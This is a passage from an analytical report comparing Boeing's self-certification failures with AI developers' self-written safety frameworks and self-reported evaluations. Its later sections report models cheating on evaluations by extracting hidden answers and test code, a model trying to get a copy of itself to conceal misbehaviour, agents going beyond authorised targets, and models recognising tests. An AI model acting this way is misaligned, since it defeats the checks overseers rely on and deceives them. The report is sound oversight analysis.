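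The routine may start when a manager, out of kindness or caution, softens a bad report to a superior, who senses this but does not ask. Soon nobody can discuss the subject, or mention that it is off limits. Argyris thought that organisations in this state could still correct simple errors, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. But they could not ask whether the thermostat was set to the right temperature, because that would mean questioning someone's decision. His evidence came mostly from cases he had observed or advised on, so it is better evidence of how such routines work than of how common they are.

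These failures need different remedies. A newcomer can see a fault that everyone else has got used to, but will soon learn to keep quiet if the organisation punishes people for mentioning it. Protecting people who speak up doesn't help if nobody recognises the fault.

### Boeing

Both failures occurred at Boeing, which has a formal duty to check itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, employees paid by the company judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design or a finished aircraft meets federal rules.

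Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had increased how far the software could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing still assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within about four seconds.

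Boeing had the main facts about a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software years before the first crash, but did not correct it. According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

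Boeing's handling of a cockpit alert looks more like normalisation. The alert should have warned pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a 2020 software update. It told the FAA and the airlines only after the first crash. The FAA made a similar error. After that crash, it predicted as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

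There is also evidence of defensive routines at Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey of employees who did the FAA's work, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Theories of culture may explain why so few people objected, but Boeing also had a lot of money at stake. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so anything that drew attention to the new software could be expensive.

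Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened the FAA's control over the delegated employees and banned managers from interfering with them. In February 2024 an expert panel created by that law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not removed opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still influence these employees' pay.

Boeing had another failure on 5 January 2024, when a panel filling an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers had removed the panel at the factory to repair some rivets and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. They had not recorded the removal either, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. Boeing had known for years that workers were not following its procedure for removing parts, and the NTSB concluded that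 Boeing's attempts to correct this had been ineffective. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for failing to act on repeated violations.

Boeing found the fault and tried to fix it, but nobody made sure that the fix worked on the factory floor. Stopping a production line until workers follow a procedure is expensive, as is pausing the training of an AI model, whereas reminding staff costs almost nothing.

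In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of violations around the time of the accident. The FAA said that in one of them, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague, who was acting on the agency's behalf, to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards.

Later that month, on 29 September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It had stopped Boeing from doing so in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and FAA inspectors would now issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This makes it possible to check Boeing's judgement directly, because aircraft from the same production line should be about equally good whichever week it is. If the FAA's inspectors keep finding more faults than Boeing's employees do, the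 employees are probably missing some.

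## AI developers' safety frameworks as self-written standards

The companies that develop the most powerful AI models write their own safety rules, called frontier safety frameworks, and judge their models against them, whereas Boeing's employees judge aircraft against rules that the FAA wrote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish one, and four more later made the same promise. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks' contents.

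### What a framework contains

A typical framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make severe harm more likely. OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches High, the lower threshold, if it would give a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical, the upper threshold, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

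The company tests each model to see whether it has reached a threshold, and each threshold comes with safeguards. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises them, but they can act without the group. A committee of the board can overrule the leaders.

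Some frameworks also contain exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes one in the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Finally, companies can amend their own frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026.

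An AI developer writes each part of its safety framework, decides what it means and can change it. Federal contractors and banks had less freedom, because the government prescribed the contractors' method and a supervisor had to approve the banks' risk models.

Anthropic's first review of its own compliance, in October 2024, shows on a small scale how a developer can change its own standard after failing to meet it. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and the new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. The extension may well have been sensible, because Anthropic had found that the shorter deadline led to rushed tests, but a company usually can't extend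 a regulator's deadline itself.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared the twelve frameworks with good practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The researchers, from the risk management group SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

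Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers chose a demanding benchmark, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is.

A second calculation avoids some of this problem by comparing companies with each other. Stelling and colleagues combined the best mark that any company had earned on each criterion, which gave a total of 54%, compared with a median of 18%. A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying promises that other companies have already made, but the remaining 46 points would require promises that no company has made.

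The 54% may somewhat overestimate what is feasible. The researchers made 780 judgements, so some marks are probably too generous, and picking the highest of twelve marks for each criterion will tend to select those. Some of the best promises may also have been easy to make, because a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise strict safeguards without expecting to need them soon. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as the leading developers.

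The gap between the combined best marks and the median was largest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Companies could copy much of the governance they lack from banks or airlines. In risk analysis, the combined best marks reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had the same weakness.

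Internal audit was almost absent from the frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for it. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework falls under the company's independent internal audit, though it didn't make clear whether the auditors assess the risks or only check that staff followed procedures. OpenAI scored 90% for its board committee, which can demand reports from the company's leaders and reverse their decisions, but its framework doesn't commit to giving the committee auditors who could check those reports.

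Outside review was more common but often narrow. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year and retained that commitment in the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had assessed a model's risks and sent the assessment to the board, but would not have to judge whether the assessment was right. A similar review at the hospital with the misleading hand-hygiene figures could have found that the observers had made their rounds and filled in their forms correctly, even though the figures were misleading.

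The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader assessment. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. Five companies appear in both.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Safety Index | Overall grade, Safety Index |
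|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two assessments agree about who is ahead, but they are not independent, because the index's four framework indicators are the four areas that Stelling and colleagues used. The order can change when scorers use other criteria. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because they counted only explicit promises, and Google DeepMind used more tentative wording. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

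Both assessments also depend on what companies choose to reveal. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. The index's experts also had research papers, published test results and answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Neither group inspected a company. A careful developer could therefore score badly because its framework is short, and a developer could score well on promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues mention, for example, that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without the report of test results that its framework had promised.

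The scorers also have their own views. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's assessment. The institute's panel includes the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The index also gives companies credit for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's survey, though these don't count towards the framework grade. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results. Stelling and colleagues published the quotation and reasoning behind every mark, so a company that disputes a mark can point to the sentence it thinks the researchers misread.

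### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A self-written standard protects the public only if the developer keeps it when following it becomes expensive. Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would stop developing and releasing more dangerous models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, although it had hoped they would act once models became more capable. Third, some of the safeguards it might need later were beyond any single company. The think tank RAND had described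 security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It could have kept the pledge by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

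The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and lists stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if every competitor with a similar model can make a strong case that its model is safe. In the second case, Anthropic will wait until it matches them. It admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either condition is met.

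In place of the pledge, Anthropic promises to publish safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review a report if it covers an extremely capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. They can criticise Anthropic publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information. That freedom is an improvement on the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues marked, none of which promised it to outside evaluators. But Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether a report leaves out enough to require the review. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

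Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, agree that competition is a real problem but dispute part of the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that a company that paused would send a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might push governments or competitors to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends releasing the model would have much less effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the new reports. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause, though this doesn't show that they were copying Anthropic.

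The public's loss depends partly on how strong the pledge was. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and the exception for competitors already gave it a way to avoid pausing. They ended up more positive than they began, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company won't keep.

The old pledge also created an incentive to understate risk, because the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold have a strong reason to say no if crossing it may stop the company's work. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but German banks faced a similar incentive when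 their loan gradings determined how much capital they had to hold, and they understated their risks. Version 3.0 reduces the pressure because admitting to a high risk is now less likely to force a pause. The public may therefore get more honest grading, but with weaker promises about what the company will do when the risk is high.

A change Anthropic made to its policy in February 2026 shows why outsiders remain suspicious. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks of models with goals of their own. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic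 had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which served much of the purpose of the old rule. But an outsider can't tell whether the company removed the threshold because it was badly designed or because a model was about to cross it.

Anthropic explained its changes at length, but Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI had made some of their promises vaguer without clear reasons. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI research, from one of its thresholds. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on what a model could do, but the company left them out of the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack skills.

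### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

Even when a safety framework's text stays the same, the company decides what it means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which was the first of its models that it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

A watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. These safeguards address misalignment, the danger that a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by acting deceptively or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it had meant them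 only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in OpenAI's tests, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed.

OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. It also questioned the claim about autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already been the best in the world at completing tasks on its own.

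OpenAI may be honestly describing what it had always intended. But it has admitted that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. When it was uncertain about cybersecurity, it assumed that the model was dangerous, but when it was uncertain about autonomy, it assumed that the model was not, which excused it from the extra safeguards. It also published its reading of the rule with the model, when it already knew which reading the model would satisfy. The complaint would have been much weaker if OpenAI had published the same reading six months earlier.

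Under the framework, no outsider was responsible for settling the question. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to follow their published frameworks, but the state's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

More precise rules would help, but companies can still dispute when they apply. According to Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, xAI's framework barred it from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

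Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google first replied that the existing ones applied. It later said that it had also done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe, but outsiders had no results to check.

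### Promises to the White House

The closest thing to a count of kept promises covers an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. The White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to make them in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024.

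The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero in this area.

These scores can be too low because only one of the eight commitments involved reporting to the public. A company may guard its model weights well without saying so, and secrecy is easier to justify for security than for most things. But at least one company met each of the three security questions, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

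The scores can also be too high. Four of the 30 questions were about labelling AI-generated sound and images. Companies that made no models of this kind automatically got full marks on those questions, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that undermined it.

The commitments were often so vague that careful readers disagreed about them. Two researchers marked each answer separately, gave the same mark in 76% of cases, and had to discuss the rest with their colleagues. They had no stake in the results, whereas a company deciding whether it has "empowered" its own safety team has a stake in the answer.

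The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal practices were already closer to the commitments. The opposite happened in Responsible Care, where dirtier companies were more likely to join, but either pattern makes the effect of joining just as hard to measure.

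Companies did best on promises that were also good for business. All sixteen described what their models could do, which helps sell them. Only Google and Inflection published enough evidence to show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

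## The evaluations AI developers report about their own models

AI companies rely mostly on tests they choose, run and mark themselves to describe what their models can do. For each result, a developer picks a test, a model version, the tools and settings the model uses, and a scoring rule. The developer then decides what the score implies about risk and how much to publish. Each of these choices can change the result, even if no one cheats.

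A developer has reason to want high scores on some tests and low scores on others. A high score for coding helps to sell a model, whereas a high score for helping to make weapons may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay the release. A coding test that underrates the model therefore hurts sales, while a weapons test that underrates it makes the model look safer.

### A test that OpenAI withdrew

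Developers often use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark, because the results are easy to compare. According to Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, automatically marked questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such questions can test how much virology a model knows, but not whether a novice could grow a virus with its help.

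OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, in August 2024. By February 2026 it had concluded that the benchmark was contaminated, meaning that some of the problems had probably appeared in models' training data. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Each task is based on a past change to a real software project, and the model must write code that passes the tests for that change. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

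An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34%. Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, so they rejected correct solutions. Others were so lenient that unfinished work could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

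The top-scoring model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

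OpenAI still deserves credit for looking for faults in a test it had recommended, having engineers check the same tasks as its AI agents, publishing the result and withdrawing the recommendation. But this kind of self-correction should come most easily to an organisation, because nobody had to stop a product. OpenAI says its evaluations inform its safety decisions, but it did not say whether the faulty scores had affected any of those decisions.

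### Versions and settings

Developers can usually test several versions of a model. The public version has safety training and often filters, while a "helpful-only" version has less safety training and so refuses less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, reports a test of how well a helpful-only version could run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had tested only the public version, refusals might have hidden an ability that a determined user could still draw out.

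The version of a model that people test may also differ from the one the company releases. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' 2025 models and found cases where the two versions differed and cases where they were the same. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic then compared outside testers' findings with its own tests of the final version. xAI said it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through its last round of safety tests.

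Settings can affect a score even more than the version does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. A model plays them through a harness, the software that passes it each position and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

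The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compresses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
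| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in OpenAI's harness with the reasoning setting at "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Both results are genuine, but the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the score from OpenAI's harness is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's features would get. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

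Benchmark scores can mislead when they are repeated without naming the harness that produced them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in a different, standard harness. TNW admits that its coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra still led by a wide margin, 62.7% to 7.8%. OpenAI had already shown in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol also benefited from the features missing from the standard harness.

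OpenAI looked for better settings after getting a score that seemed too low. A developer has less reason to do this when a model does badly on a test of weapon-making. Yet that is where the public most needs to know what the model can do with good tools, because an attacker would not have to use the standard harness.

### How to count cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it added code to its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

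METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts where Sol cheated gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Each estimate was also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks.

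Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves eight honestly, fails eight and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those four tasks are left out and 60% if cheating counts as success. A test that estimates the task length at which success falls to 50% could therefore give a length well below or well above that of these tasks, depending on how cheating is counted.

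No scoring rule is obviously right. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can solve the task, but it might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer could publish only the 11.3-hour figure without lying, but its readers wouldn't know how much that figure depended on the scoring rule.

METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the outside test gave no clear answer, METR had to rely on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI itself had provided.

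### When the model marks the work

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, messages and documents for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

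The grader is separate, but it probably shares some of the first model's errors. It isn't clear whether those errors would raise or lower the figure, or which Anthropic would prefer. A high figure helps Anthropic promote Claude and supports its warnings about the pace of AI, while a low one keeps the company further from its own threshold for automated AI research.

The figure also depends on how the grader rated borderline cases. More than 90% of the work was at the level of "collaboration" or above, so collaboration alone covered about 64%. If the grader had rated a tenth of the collaboration work one level too low, the true figure would be about 32%. If it had rated a quarter of the work that Claude "leads" one level too high, the true figure would be about 20%. Errors of this size could not explain the rise since February unless the grading changed. Anthropic could check the ratings by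 having people grade a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in one July week went to safety work. It chose a less flattering rule for this figure. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, when work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work.

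### From a score to a risk

Even a perfectly scored test doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" abilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" abilities, which concern new ones. In the system card, Anthropic justifies this largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly in the tests, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit a model's ability to stand in for scarce experts.

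Relying on the earlier judgement of Mythos 5 is sensible if Opus 5.5 is as similar to it as the tests suggest, but any mistake in that judgement carries over. Anthropic had called its CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Judging each model against the last also risks the normalisation of deviance that led NASA to accept worsening damage. Anthropic reduced the potential harm from a mistake by giving Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had used for two other models.

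Outsiders could confirm only part of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. The system card's summary says that external testing agreed with Anthropic's judgement about AI research, but it mentions no external testing of the judgement about chemical and biological weapons. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of the tests might help an attacker, but a trusted evaluator could still see the unpublished results. Supervisors can check a bank's risk model by waiting to see which borrowers default, but waiting for an attack is not an acceptable way to check a weapons assessment.

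Anthropic has also raised one of its risk ratings. In July 2026 it rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5 as "very low". For Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, released in September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low", explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Those incidents, rather than a test designed to measure misalignment, led Anthropic to give itself the less favourable rating.

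### Models that detect tests

One reason such tests can miss problems is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, as hospital staff do when they notice an observer. Volkswagen deliberately installed software that made its diesel cars run more cleanly during official emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

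If a model can recognise when it is being tested, the test can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will overstep in only 2% of tests. If its successor oversteps just as often in real use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%.

In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", though it did not give a rate. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed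 much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

This makes good results harder to interpret. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that had learned to recognise this sort of test could also score 0%. Astra's true rate could also be above zero, since even a model that never oversteps in 100 trials could have a true rate as high as about 3%.

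Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Testers can vary the clues that might reveal a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, but usually only the developer has those records.

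### What outside reviewers concluded

In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the tests for misalignment, which might have been less reliable if Opus 4.6 could tell it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected they had missed more. It said it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

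In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a different Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

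The survey's most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. A 45% chance would be alarming, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or had become more sceptical about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

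METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up could still only make the model look less capable, because nobody went back to the other 11, some of whom may also have misread the question.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, so the review improved the public record. But Anthropic could not have used the evidence from public use to decide whether to release the model.

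METR has also agreed with OpenAI, finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, was a low-risk improvement on earlier models, with a time horizon of about two hours and 42 minutes. METR's published assessments generally support the developers' conclusions about these models, even where it thinks the evidence is weak. They do not show how often developers are right in general, because few companies submit to this kind of review and METR's contracts gave both developers some control over what it could publish.

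Government institutes have tested models as well. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among those that tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Both also tested its safeguards. OpenAI summarised the outside evaluators' main findings itself, let the evaluators check the facts, and had the final say over what went into the system card. The public therefore learned about many of these tests mainly through OpenAI.

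### What developers publish

Of the eight companies in the comparison, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not mention any external safety testing of the models it covered. Google DeepMind and xAI said that outsiders had tested their models but did not name them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai named the testers, and Z.ai's was a research academy under a government ministry. Some companies may have had external testing done that they did not disclose.

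Readers need to know more than who ran an evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers would have to explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Readers of the Astra and Sol results needed this kind of information about the harness and the treatment of cheating.

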